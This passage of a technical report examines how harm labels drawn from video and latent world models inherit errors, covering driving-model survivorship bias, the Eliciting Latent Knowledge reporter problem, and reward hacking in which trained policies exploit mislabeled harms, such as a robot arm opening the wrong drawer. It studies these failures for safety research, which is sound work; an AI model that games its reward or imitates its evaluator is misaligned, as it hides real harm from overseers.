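| World | Decoding score, linear probe | Edit through the probe | Edit through the inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello, simpler placement, tokens never flip | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
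| Othello, standard placement, tokens never flip | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.87 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

The Othello model with the most accurate probe had the output that responded least to edits. In Rayworld, the edit moved the probe's reading to the new position but hardly changed the predicted frame. The inverse map did better in Rayworld, apparently because it writes a rough version of the next frame into the activations.

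High decoding scores can also come from the input alone. In Rayworld, a small nonlinear probe scored 0.973 on the trained model and 0.945 on a network with random weights. Almost all of that score therefore reflects what a probe can work out from the observations, regardless of training. Anyone proposing a state decoder for harm labels should report the same comparison.

Brodjian and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task requires. A model needs only the smallest summary of the past that allows the best predictions, known as the causal state. Under the standard Othello rules, that summary must be close to the full board. In Rayworld, the model can apparently predict the next picture by shifting recent pictures along, without computing the discs' positions in the plane. When the researchers rendered each frame from an unpredictable new viewpoint, shifting pictures was no longer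 enough. In a version with eight rays, this change raised the score for edits through the linear probe from +0.21 to +0.55. Training on many camera angles might likewise make a driving model's geometry easier to control, though these experiments covered only small transformers and a single predicted step.

In large video models, too, the activations from which a probe can decode a quantity are not always those that most affect the output. Kneifl and colleagues could make a ball roll the opposite way by adding a probe's direction to the activations, but could not steer the other quantities they decoded. Esmati and colleagues found that plausibility was easiest to decode from the later-middle layers of the small Wan model, but that adding noise to the early layers reduced the video's plausibility most.

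For a harm label, this means that the decoded gap may not determine what happens next in the rollout. A decoder may correctly report a gap of zero between the car and the cyclist while the generator follows the pattern of recent frames and shows the cyclist riding on. If the label is meant to describe the real outcome, the decoder's answer is the better one, and the trainer should end the rollout there because every later frame continues as if the collision had not happened. If the label is meant to describe the generated episode, the same answer is an error. Writing the correct gap back into the activations may not repair the video, and a decoded gap of several metres does not guarantee that the generator will keep the car and the cyclist apart in the frames that follow.

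## How the world model's errors pass into the labels

A rollout gets its harm label in two steps. The world model predicts what happens after an action, and then a reader, such as a geometry program, a judge or a state decoder, turns the prediction into a label. If the prediction is wrong, the label inherits the error even when the reader is perfect.

### The error of a label

Three probabilities determine how often a label misses a real harm:

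- m is the chance that the world model fails to depict a harm that would really happen.
- d is the chance that the reader misses a harm that the rollout depicts.
- f is the chance that the reader reports a harm when the rollout depicts none.

Suppose an action would really cause harm. With probability m, the rollout shows no harm, and the reader then reports none with probability 1 − f. With probability 1 − m, the rollout shows the harm, and the reader misses it with probability d. Adding the two cases gives

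miss rate = m(1 − f) + (1 − m)d.

A perfect reader has d = 0 and f = 0, and its miss rate is m.

Harmless actions require a fourth probability, q, the chance that the world model depicts a harm that would not happen. The same reasoning gives

false-alarm rate = q(1 − d) + (1 − q)f.

A label is informative only if "harm" is a more likely label for harmful actions than for harmless ones. The difference between those two chances is 1 minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate, which simplifies to

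(1 − m − q)(1 − d − f).

The first factor depends only on the world model, and the second depends only on the reader. Perfect labels score 1, and labels that ignore the real outcome score 0. The second factor cannot exceed 1, so even with a perfect reader, the score is 1 − m − q.

These formulas assume that the reader's mistakes depend only on what the rollout shows. But a head trained on real outcomes can label a rollout correctly even when its video is wrong, as World-VLA-Loop's reward head did in a few rollouts.

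### Real accidents that driving models leave out

A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison measured m and q for driving models in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026). The team used 100 dashcam videos from MM-AU, a public accident collection, all showing crashes that involved the camera car. It gave two existing driving world models, Vista and GEM, a single frame from about 2, 1.5, 1 or 0.5 seconds before impact, along with the path the car actually drove. The models received no information about how other road users would move. Each model generated one video per starting frame, and people who didn't know which model had made the video marked whether it showed a collision.

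When started half a second before impact, Vista showed the collision in 9 of the 100 cases and GEM in 12, so m is 0.91 for Vista and 0.88 for GEM. Both did worse from earlier starts, which matter more for choosing an action because half a second before impact can be too late to brake. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 5 m in that time but needs 5.56 m to stop, even when braking at 9 m/s².

The team also tested 50 collision-free clips from the same collection. Vista and GEM each showed a false collision in 2% of them, so q is 0.02. The factor 1 − m − q is therefore 0.07 for Vista and 0.10 for GEM.

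The team attributes the missing collisions to survivorship bias. Ordinary driving datasets contain almost no crashes, and when a dangerous moment appears, the driver nearly always avoids a collision. A model trained on these recordings therefore learns what follows a dangerous moment almost entirely from cases that ended safely.

For the half-second start, the team sorted the collision-free videos by how the collision failed to happen. Some of these errors are easier for a reader to catch than others:

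| What the video shows | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|
| The camera car leaves its commanded path, for example by stopping | Comparing the motion on screen with the command |
| The other road user moves in step with the camera car, or the scene freezes | A freeze is visible, but matched speeds can look normal |
| The other road user speeds up, slows down or turns away | Possibly nothing |
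| The other road user fades out of view | Earlier frames, which still show it |

The first two rows cover nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes for both models, and the most common error is departing from the commanded path. In those videos, the label describes a different action from the one the trainer asked about. For example, if the command was to drive on but the video shows the car stopping, a label of "harmless" describes stopping.

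The error in the third row is harder to detect. For one recorded rear-end crash, GEM generated a video in which the car ahead accelerated away. Cars often do this, so a reader would have no reason to doubt the video.

### Training on accidents as well as ordinary driving

The Wisconsin team then built what it calls a neutral world model from Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator. The training set combined 7,700 clips of routine driving from the nuScenes dataset with 7,939 clips from MM-AU, of which 6,194 contained a crash. The team repeated clips of turns to balance the set, and crash clips made up 41% of the resulting training samples.

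The team also changed the loss. An ordinary diffusion loss weights every part of the picture equally, so the road and background dominate it. The new loss multiplies the squared error at each location by 1 + A, where A is larger in regions that contain other road users. An error in a cyclist's position therefore adds more to the loss than an equal error in the sky.

When started half a second before impact, the neutral model showed the collision in 86 of the same 100 accidents, so m falls to 0.14. It also showed more false collisions on the 50 ordinary MM-AU clips, 8% compared with 2%, but the factor 1 − m − q still rises to 0.78. On 100 routine nuScenes clips, no model showed false collisions in more than 1%.

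The 86% may be somewhat inflated. The neutral model had trained on other videos from the same accident collection, and the path it received may have contained a hint of the collision. The model reads the path at four points, the first about 0.8 seconds after the start. When the start is half a second before impact, all four points come after the crash, and a path that ends abruptly could suggest a collision. The team smoothed the paths, which should weaken the hint, but a path planned for an action that nobody has taken would not contain one.

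It is also unclear how much the new loss contributed, because the team compared versions with and without it only on how closely generated road users followed prescribed paths, not on the accident test.

### A worked example with 1,000 situations

Suppose a developer labels 1,000 situations, 50 of which would really end in a collision. This assumed 5% base rate is far higher than the rate in ordinary driving. The table uses the half-second values of m and the MM-AU values of q. It compares a perfect reader with one that misses 10% of depicted collisions and raises a false alarm on 5% of rollouts that depict none. The counts are averages, so some are not whole numbers.

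| World model and reader | Real collisions found | Real collisions missed | False alarms | Share of harm labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista, perfect | 4.5 | 45.5 | 19 | 19% |
| GEM, perfect | 6 | 44 | 19 | 24% |
| Neutral model, perfect | 43 | 7 | 76 | 36% |
| Vista, imperfect | 6.3 | 43.7 | 64 | 9% |
| GEM, imperfect | 7.6 | 42.4 | 64 | 11% |
| Neutral model, imperfect | 39 | 11 | 112 | 26% |

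With Vista, the perfect reader finds fewer real collisions than the imperfect one. Some of the imperfect reader's false alarms fall on rollouts from which Vista left out a real collision, so it gets those labels right by luck. A perfect reader finds 38.5 more collisions with the neutral model than with Vista, and no improvement to the reader could produce a similar gain.

Overall accuracy would hide this difference. With a perfect reader, 93.6% of the labels from Vista are right, compared with 91.7% of those from the neutral model. Labelling every situation harmless would be right 95% of the time. Developers therefore need to report missed harms and false alarms separately.

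The neutral model's 76 false alarms are a rough estimate. Four false collisions in 50 clips are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 19%, which would produce roughly 30 to 180 false alarms. If the situations resembled nuScenes, where the rate was at most 1%, there would be 10 or fewer false alarms, and at least 80% of the harm labels would be right. The base rate matters just as much. With only 5 real collisions in 1,000 situations and q still at 0.08, about 5% of the harm labels would be right.

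A developer might try generating several videos per situation and recording harm if any of them shows a collision. If Vista's errors were independent from one video to the next, ten videos would catch 61% of real collisions, but the false-alarm rate would rise from 2% to 18%. However, a model that has learned to generate safe endings may leave out the same collision every time. The reported results use only one video per input, so they don't show whether Vista's errors are independent.

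### Choosing between two actions

A harm label for planning has to differ between a dangerous action and a safer one in the same situation. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tests this by generating one video per candidate path and scoring each for safety, progress and comfort. A geometry program detects road users in the frames and estimates their positions on the ground. If a road user comes within 0.5 m of the car, the program cuts the score by at least half, and by more the earlier this happens.

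The first test used 200 scenes from the NAVSIM driving benchmark in which two driving policies proposed different paths. In each scene, one path scored above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. The paths chosen with Vista's videos averaged 0.637, and those chosen with the neutral model's averaged 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have averaged 0.959. These averages imply that Vista's videos led to the better path in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes and the neutral model's in roughly 77% to 82%, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

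For the second test, the team drove a research van at low speed while someone pulled a pedestrian dummy across its path. In six trials, the team picked 30 moments before the dummy began to cross and 30 after the human driver had started to respond. At each moment, the program chose between driving on and braking, and the driver's own action counted as the correct answer.

| World model | Correct before the crossing (drive on) | Correct during the response (brake) |
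|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Neutral model | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Vista did worse than chance during the response because its errors all favoured driving on. In one of its videos, the dummy stayed at about the same distance even though the van was supposed to be approaching it. The neutral model made three errors, all at the last moment before the dummy moved, when it favoured braking too early.

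The second test is small and the van never hit anything, but the objection about hints in the path applies less to it because no crash shaped the paths. The neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate a video, which is too slow for live use in a car but acceptable for labelling.

Learned models that predict positions can miss far fewer collisions. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) describes a driving system with a language world model whose predictions include the future positions of nearby vehicles. On recorded traffic, it detected 91% of collisions and raised false alarms for 10% of safe actions. A baseline that assumes every vehicle keeps its current velocity caught about as many dangerous actions, but raised false alarms for 17% of safe ones. The data and time spans differ from the Wisconsin tests, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But they suggest that many collisions are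 easy to predict from positions and speeds, and that Vista and GEM fail even in cases that should be easy.

### Collisions with the wrong severity

A rollout can show a real collision but give it the wrong severity. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs vehicle speeds from generated crash videos and checks whether the impact conserves momentum. Its measure divides the change in total momentum by the sum of each vehicle's mass times its speed before impact. The benchmark also penalises any gain in kinetic energy, which an ordinary crash cannot produce.

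Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits an identical stationary car, and the video shows both moving off at 7 m/s. Total momentum rises from 15,000 to 21,000 kg·m/s, a relative error of 0.4. Kinetic energy falls slightly, so the energy check does not detect the error. If the struck car leaves at 7 m/s, the striking car must slow to 3 m/s, a loss of 7 m/s (25 km/h). The video shows it losing only 3 m/s (11 km/h), so a severity label based on that loss would be less than half the correct value.

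Chen and colleagues found that videos of high visual quality often contain severe violations of this kind. They exclude generators that receive every vehicle's path as input, because the user has already decided which vehicle hits which. The neutral world model also accepts such paths, but the Wisconsin team left them out of the accident and action-selection tests. If a developer supplies them, the collision label comes from the developer's input rather than from the world model's prediction.

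### What happens when a small change decides the outcome

Luo and colleagues used three levels of testing to examine whether a small change in the opening frame changes the generated outcome when it should. The first level consists of the Flip Test's pairs of nearly identical frames, on which even the best video model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, scored below chance.

Most failures occurred because the two videos in a pair ended the same way. Where both judges gave a clear verdict, this happened in 72% of real pairs and 89% of simulated ones. The judges' misreadings explain only part of the result. Gemini Omni Flash solved 55 of the 300 pairs, and another 51 had an unclear video or a disagreement between the judges. Even if all 51 had been successes, it would have solved only 35% of the pairs.

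The second level adds controls. The researchers rendered a box at four equally spaced positions at the edge of a desk, with the tipping point between the second and third. A model that responds to the box's position should change its ending only at the middle step, from the second position to the third. All eleven video models changed their endings about equally often at every step. The difference in rate between the middle step and the outer ones ranged from −0.07 to +0.07, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that predicted the outcome in words from the same frames, changed its answer at 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the outer ones.

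The third level covers 30 positions per scene, on both sides of the boundary. For the three video models tested, the probability of showing the event differed by at most 0.06 between the two sides. This difference corresponds to 1 − m − q, so even a perfect reader would learn almost nothing about the real outcome from these videos.

The opening frames contained the necessary information. Gemini 4 Argon, working as a coding agent that measures the image before answering, solved 93.3% of the real pairs and got over 99% of the sweep frames right. Gemini Omni Flash could draw most of the endings when the prompt stated them, but a developer cannot obtain labels this way because the prompt writer must already know the outcome.

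### Why labels are least reliable near the boundary

Even a model that responds to the situation will make most of its mistakes where a small difference decides whether harm occurs. In the example of the car and the cyclist, a car braking at 8 m/s² would overrun the gap by 0.25 m. If the world model places the stopping point 0.30 m too early, the rollout shows no contact. The same error would not change the label if the car were going to overrun by 2 m.

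The table assumes that the generated stopping point has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The last column adds an optimistic bias, with the generated car stopping 0.5 m too early on average.

| Distance by which the real car overruns the gap | Collisions missed without bias | Collisions missed with optimistic bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 31% | 69% |
| 1.00 m | 2% | 16% |
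| 2.00 m | below 0.01% | 0.1% |

A better reader would reduce the combined error only slightly here. If the reader's error has a standard deviation of 0.15 m and is independent of the world model's, the combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.15²) = 0.52 m. With a perfect reader, it would still be 0.50 m.

The vision-language model that Luo and colleagues tested without tools roughly follows this pattern. Gemini 4 Argon, answering directly from the image, was right on 38% of the sweep frames closest to the boundary and exceeded 90% only from eleven steps away. The video models do not follow it. Their curves stay flat to the ends of the sweep, and for each task they mostly show the same outcome whichever side of the boundary the scene is on. A developer therefore cannot assume that discarding scenes near the boundary will leave reliable labels, and has to measure how far from the boundary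 a particular model starts to get the outcome right.

### When the latent state already encodes the wrong future

A state decoder is unaffected by errors in generating the frames, but during a rollout it reads latent states that the world model has predicted. If a latent state encodes the wrong future, even an accurate decoder will output it.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal show a related failure with a simulated car. They trained its world model on normal driving, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The model kept predicting the training speed, so the safety filter that relied on the model's latent states classified the car as safe for too long, and the car crashed.

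With the same change in the cyclist example, the model would predict that the car covers 5 m in half a second, leaving a gap of 1.00 m, but the real car would cover 7.5 m and would already have hit the bicycle. A good decoder would output the same wrong gap, the generated video would show it, and a judge watching the video would report no contact.

To detect this error, the developer needs the recorded result of the same action from the same starting point. Validation on generated data cannot reveal it, because the decoder is compared only with the outcome the world model depicted. A decoder attached to Vista could match every generated video and still miss 91% of the accidents in the Wisconsin test. Validation on recorded frames is also insufficient, because the decoder then receives latent states computed from real images instead of those the world model predicts. *MEND* (2026) uses a suitable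 standard, defining a hallucinated latent state by comparison with the environment's true behaviour and using decoded images only for inspection.

Warning signals computed inside the model may not reveal the error either. *When World Models Lie* tests two such signals. The first is the disagreement between networks that Seo and colleagues used in their safety filter. It stayed below its alarm threshold until the car crashed, because the networks all made similar wrong predictions. The second measures inconsistency between successive safety estimates. It stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the slippery region, because the estimates all came from the same wrong model.

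The distance between the predicted latent state and the one computed from the next real image rose sharply. But this measurement needs an image taken after the action, so it cannot be used to check a label for an action that hasn't been carried out.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found another reason for false confidence in Dreamer's type of world model in *Biased Dreams*. Over long rollouts, the latent states drift towards regions that the training data covers well, so disagreement among the networks falls even as the rollout moves further from what would really happen. If most of the well-covered states are safe, as in ordinary driving data, this drift could turn a developing accident into routine driving without the disagreement measure flagging the error.

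Hansen and Wang got more encouraging results with three warning signals that need no labels, including how much the predicted next state varies with the random noise. All three tracked rollout error on 9,000 held-out sequences. Those sequences came from tasks in the training set, where the main problem was too little data about some situations, whereas in Cao and Bansal's test the physics changed while the images stayed familiar. Internal signals are therefore better at detecting unfamiliar situations than familiar-looking ones in which the model's predictions are wrong.

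### When only the frames are wrong

Hansen and Wang also trace errors to different parts of the world model, which helps show when a decoder can do better than a reader of the video.

| Where the error begins | Label decoded from the latent state | Label read from the frames |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder misrepresents the opening scene | Inherits the error | Inherits the error |
| The prediction ignores the action | Nearly the same for every action | Nearly the same for every action |
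| The predicted latent state is wrong for another reason | Inherits the error | Inherits the error |
| The latent state is right but the frames are wrong | Can be correct | Inherits the error |

The encoder can make an error before any prediction begins. For example, it may represent an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from the training data, so that every later step takes place in the wrong maze. A model may also ignore actions. To test for this, Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions among recorded examples and measured how much the prediction error changed. If the error hardly changes, the model cannot supply separate harm labels for braking and continuing to drive.

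The last row is the only case in which reading the latent state avoids an inherited error. Dai and colleagues used NoPeWorld to predict contacts that the video did not show, which is close to this case. Ghorbani's tests on models of human movement suggest that the case may be less common than high decoding scores imply.

A developer with recorded outcomes can distinguish these cases by running the decoder twice, once on the predicted latent state and once on the latent state computed from the real image of the same moment. If only the second answer is right, the error is in the prediction. If both are right but the video shows no harm, the error is in the frames. If both are wrong, the decoder may be poor, or the encoder may have made safe and dangerous situations too similar to tell apart, an overlap that Mootz and colleagues measured.

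## What a harm reporter trained on these labels learns

A harm reporter trained on labels from rollouts may copy the world model's mistakes, or it may become more accurate than its labels. The outcome depends on where the labels come from and whether their errors follow a pattern the reporter can learn.

### Three reporters that fit the same labels

Let x stand for a situation together with a planned action. If a judge labels rollouts, training could produce any of three harm reporters:

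- A real-outcome reporter gives r(x), whether harm would happen in the physical world.
- A depicted-outcome reporter gives w(x), whether the world model's rollout would show harm.
- A judge-imitating reporter gives j(x), the judge's verdict on that rollout.

Developers want r(x). But training only compares the reporter's output with the label, so if r, w and j agree on every training example, all three reporters have the same loss. A million clips of obvious crashes and empty roads would not help to choose between them. They differ in cases like these:

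| Case | Real outcome | Depicted outcome | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car hits a parked van in plain view, and the video shows it | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| The car heads for a wall, and the video shows it passing through | Harm | No harm | No harm, unless the judge counts overlap as a crash |
| A pedestrian vanishes just before the car arrives | Harm | No harm | Depends on whether the judge notices |
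| The car turns into a cyclist who has left the camera's view | Harm | Nothing shown | No harm |
| A robot arm briefly strikes a hand, and the video shows it | Harm | Harm | No harm, if the judge's sampled frames miss it |
| The car narrowly misses a cyclist, but the two overlap on screen | No harm | No harm | Possibly harm |

When the training set does include such cases, the loss is lower for whichever reporter matches the source of the labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 situations, a perfect reader labelled Vista's rollouts. A real-outcome reporter's answers would differ from about 65 of those labels, and a depicted-outcome reporter's from none. The depicted-outcome reporter would also score higher in tests on further rollouts with labels from the same source.

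### The argument from Eliciting Latent Knowledge

The concern that a reporter will learn to predict its labeller comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes the camera video and a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some actions could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering internally.

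The obvious remedy is to attach a reporter to the predictor as a second head and train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into an answer. The "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. If the labels are all correct, both reporters give the same answers on the training cases and have the same loss, so it is unclear which one training would find. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

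A judge-imitating reporter is a human simulator, except that the judge it imitates need not be human. The depicted-outcome reporter is a further possibility that doesn't arise in the vault story, where the predictor understands the situation and only the people are fooled. A driving world model can itself be wrong, and then even a perfect direct translator passes on the model's error.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe this as the difference between an honest answer, which is the system's own best guess, and a truthful answer, which is correct. They prove that the two are the same for a sufficiently capable system with enough information. Vista left out 91 of 100 real collisions, so it is far from meeting that condition.

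They also prove two results about training. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every system that does as well as possible on the training objective under all conditions will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator. Their evaluator need not be a person, so the results also apply to a world model followed by a judge.

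The second result assumes a training procedure that doesn't favor any of several equally capable systems. Real training often favors functions that are easier to compute, which could help or hurt. A separate network might learn "solid things collide" more easily than it learns a generator's particular patterns. A head on the world model's own latent state can probably compute the depicted outcome more easily, because that state already encodes much of it.

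Developers could try to make training favor the right reporter. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals to reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could also earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose among answers a person would find believable. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a language model during training how reliable the evaluator is, then asking for the ideal evaluator's answer when the model is used. A developer could similarly tag each harm label as coming from a physics simulator, a geometry program or a judge. The reporter would then have to extrapolate to a source better than any in its training data, and nobody has shown that this works for harm labels.

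### Which label errors the reporter copies

A reporter cannot copy errors that it has no means of predicting. Suppose a world model leaves out collisions purely at random, and a perfect reader labels its rollouts. Among situations that look alike to the reporter, training pushes its output towards the share labelled as harm. With the error rates measured in the Wisconsin accident tests, the outputs would be:

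| World model | Output when the action would really cause a collision | Output when it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral model | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| Vista | 0.09 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a reporter trained on the neutral model's labels would be right every time, even though many of those labels were wrong. A reporter trained on Vista's labels would never flag an action at that threshold, but it would still rank dangerous actions above safe ones, and a threshold of 0.05 would separate them.

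*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) reports a case of a model that improved on its labels. A classifier learned to recognise farmland in satellite data from an existing map with many errors. When marking a spot as cultivated, the map was right 69% of the time and the classifier 86%, as judged by independent human interpretation. The map's isolated errors had averaged out over 8.6 million pixels. The classifier would have learned any mistake that the map made consistently for one type of land.

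The world model's errors are unlikely to be random in this sense. Vista predicts from a camera image and a planned path, the same inputs a harm reporter receives. Apart from the generator's random noise, the depicted outcome depends only on these inputs. The real outcome also depends on things outside the image, such as the grip of the tyres, so w(x) may be easier to learn than r(x). If Vista drew collisions with lorries but never with cyclists, the reporter would learn that driving into cyclists is harmless, and changing the threshold would not correct that.

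*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact result for linear models trained with squared error. A student model inherits the part of its supervisors' error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two worlds. The student ends with an error of 3 in one world and 6 in the other, depending only on whether it can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error. Without true labels, the developer cannot tell which world they are in, however much data they have. Harm reporters are not linear, but a more flexible network can usually represent more of its supervisors' errors.

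The length of training also affects what the reporter learns. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that a well-pretrained student quickly becomes more accurate than its supervisor, then slowly drifts back towards the supervisor's error level as it fits the supervisor's systematic mistakes. A developer could stop training early, but would need some real outcomes to know when to stop.

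### Harm outside the camera's view

A video world model has to keep track of a cyclist who has left the frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested this ability with 225 tasks in which a process begins, disappears from view and then comes back, such as water filling a glass while the camera turns away. Two leading video generators, Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, continued the process in 85% of cases on average when it stayed in view, but in only 17% when the view was interrupted. Genie 3 continued the process in 3% of its tasks and never produced a fully correct video.

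*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 9,600 videos from 23 models. For example, if a cat should have jumped onto a bed while the camera was turned away, it may still be on the floor when the camera returns, or it may have vanished or become two cats. Larger models were not reliably better.

Both teams relied on vision-language models to judge what happened out of view. *World Observer* (2026) argues that such a judge can rate whether an object's return looks natural but cannot verify where the object went. This is a serious gap for harm labels. Suppose a cyclist riding beside a car leaves the front camera's view, the car turns across the cyclist's path, and the generated street ahead looks normal. The judge would have no reason to report harm, and a reporter trained on many such labels would learn that the turn is safe.

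Reading the latent state may not help. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2, had its predictor fill in the hidden region, and checked whether the prediction was closer to a scene with the ball or one without it. In a mid-sized version of the model, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases at first, and in none about 0.3 s later. A weak trace of the ball remained, but a state decoder might well miss it. After another 3,000 training steps on synthetic scenes of balls in boxes, the model's predictions included a ball that was hidden in a box, so the failure is not built into this kind of model.

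### Harm that no camera shows

Some harms are barely visible or invisible in the image even when they are in full view, like the overheated wax in the hotplate task of Kim and colleagues. They used mutual information to measure what share of the uncertainty about the safety label each camera's images remove. Colour images removed 22% and infrared images removed 80%.

Their remedy uses the extra sensor only during training. The world model receives colour images but has to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image, so it is penalised for getting the temperature wrong. At run time the robot has only the colour camera. The results over 20 trials each were:

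| World model | Pan lifted in time | Infrared brightness when the filter stepped in (limit 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour input, colour training target | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour input, colour and infrared training targets | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Colour and infrared input | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |

The extra training target apparently taught the model that lifting the pan cools the wax, but it did not make the temperature visible. The colour images still removed only 15% of the uncertainty, and the filter intervened earlier and less consistently than the one with an infrared camera. A harm reporter trained this way could learn that lifting is safer than waiting but be unable to predict whether waiting another ten seconds would cause harm.

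With the opaque bottle, the missing fact differs from case to case, and a reporter with only a colour camera has to give the same answer whether the bottle is full or empty, even if every training label is correct. Kim and colleagues handled this by lowering the predicted risk at which the robot stops, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. The colour-only system had to stop at a predicted risk of 2%, and the system with touch sensing at 24%. Both spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the colour-only system allowed 18% of harmless pours and the system with touch allowed 60%.

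### Where the evidence favours the real outcome

Labels from a physics simulator don't contain the world model's errors or a judge's. The NoPeWorld head, trained on such labels, detected contacts that the generated video did not show, so it cannot be a reporter of depicted outcomes. It also helped on images from outside its simulator.

Dai and colleagues also had to exclude a simpler rule. Every test route ends at an obstacle, so a head could score fairly well by predicting contact late in the video. They reweighted the training examples to make unsafe commands equally common at each point in time, and the trained heads intervened later on routes where contact came later. Developers can test any harm reporter by finding cases where the candidate rules' predictions differ.

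Simulator labels can also teach a network which details of the image matter. Mootz and colleagues trained a separate encoder only on safety labels. The filter that used it refused about half as many safe actions as the other two designs at the same rate of missed hazards.

This evidence covers contact with obstacles, and it supports the real-outcome reading only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. The underlying engines have no variable for concussion, pain or fear. Crash records can be used to estimate the average chance of severe injury at a given impact speed, but an estimate based on speed alone assigns a small child and a healthy adult the same risk.

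For distress, there isn't even a speed to convert into a harm label. If a robot stops ten centimetres from a patient's face, the contact label is 0 whether or not the patient is frightened. A judge could label the patient's expression in a generated video, but the generator produced that expression. A reporter trained on such labels could learn how the generator depicts frightened people and how the judge labels their expressions, rather than when a real patient would be afraid. No simulator could supply the cases needed to distinguish the two.

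## What happens when a policy is trained against the labels

Recorded data fixes how often each situation occurs, so a developer can measure the labels' average error rate and expect roughly the same rate on similar data. But a policy in training changes which situations occur. If it is rewarded for making progress without labelled harm, it learns to favour the actions that score best, including harmful ones labelled safe. In model exploitation, a policy scores well by reaching situations where the world model is wrong in its favour.

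### How selection multiplies a small error

Let x stand for a situation together with an action, and let p(x) be how often it occurs. Let e(x) be 1 if x would really cause harm but carries the label "safe", and 0 otherwise. The rate of unreported harm is

Σ p(x) · e(x).

A test on recordings measures this sum with the recordings' values of p. Training the policy leaves e unchanged and shifts p.

Suppose a car can cross a junction in 1,000 ways. The 50 fastest and 50 others would really end in a collision. The labels miss a few of these collisions at random and are otherwise correct. The policy picks the fastest crossing labelled safe.

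| Collisions labelled safe | Share of all labels that are wrong | Chance of collision if the policy picks any "safe" crossing at random | Chance of collision if it picks the fastest "safe" crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 97% |

A policy trained against labels that are 99.9% accurate still has an even chance of crashing. Faster crossings are more dangerous but also earn more reward, so a single missed collision among the fastest ones earns more than any safe crossing. If the labels missed only slow scrapes, the policy would never choose one. A developer therefore can't predict much about a trained policy's behavior from the average error rate, and needs to know whether the missed harms are among the actions that earn the most reward.

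### Success and an unreported failure can rise together

Training usually shifts a policy gradually. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a standard result for training with a penalty on straying from the initial policy. The best policy under that penalty satisfies

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the outcomes it can replace. It doesn't have to score above a real success.

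They tested this on a robot arm told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a network that watches eight frames and estimates the probability of success. It often gave high scores when the robot opened the upper drawer instead. For comparison, they trained other copies of the policy on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. They then ran policies from both groups on a real arm, with 120 trials per row:

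| Policy | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen an improvement. Robometer's AUC for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures was 0.54, close to chance. Its AUC for telling successes from all failures looked good at 0.85, but most failures were attempts that achieved almost nothing, which are easy to recognise.

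The physics in this experiment came from a simulator rather than a world model, so the reader's mistakes alone were enough to cause the result. Training could make a policy's collisions more common in the same way if a judge overlooks them and the robot makes good progress on the task while hitting something.

Luo and colleagues also used the rule to predict failures before training. On a second task, stacking a cube beside a decoy, they predicted in which of three arrangements Robometer's errors would spoil training. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but not in the other two. The prediction requires only rollouts of the initial policy and knowledge of which ones actually went wrong. To correct Robometer's errors, Luo and colleagues rescore each attempt on images in which the objects not named in the instruction are back in their starting positions.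 This requires a scene that a program can re-render, which a plain video model does not provide.

### A walking robot whose simulator almost never predicts a fall

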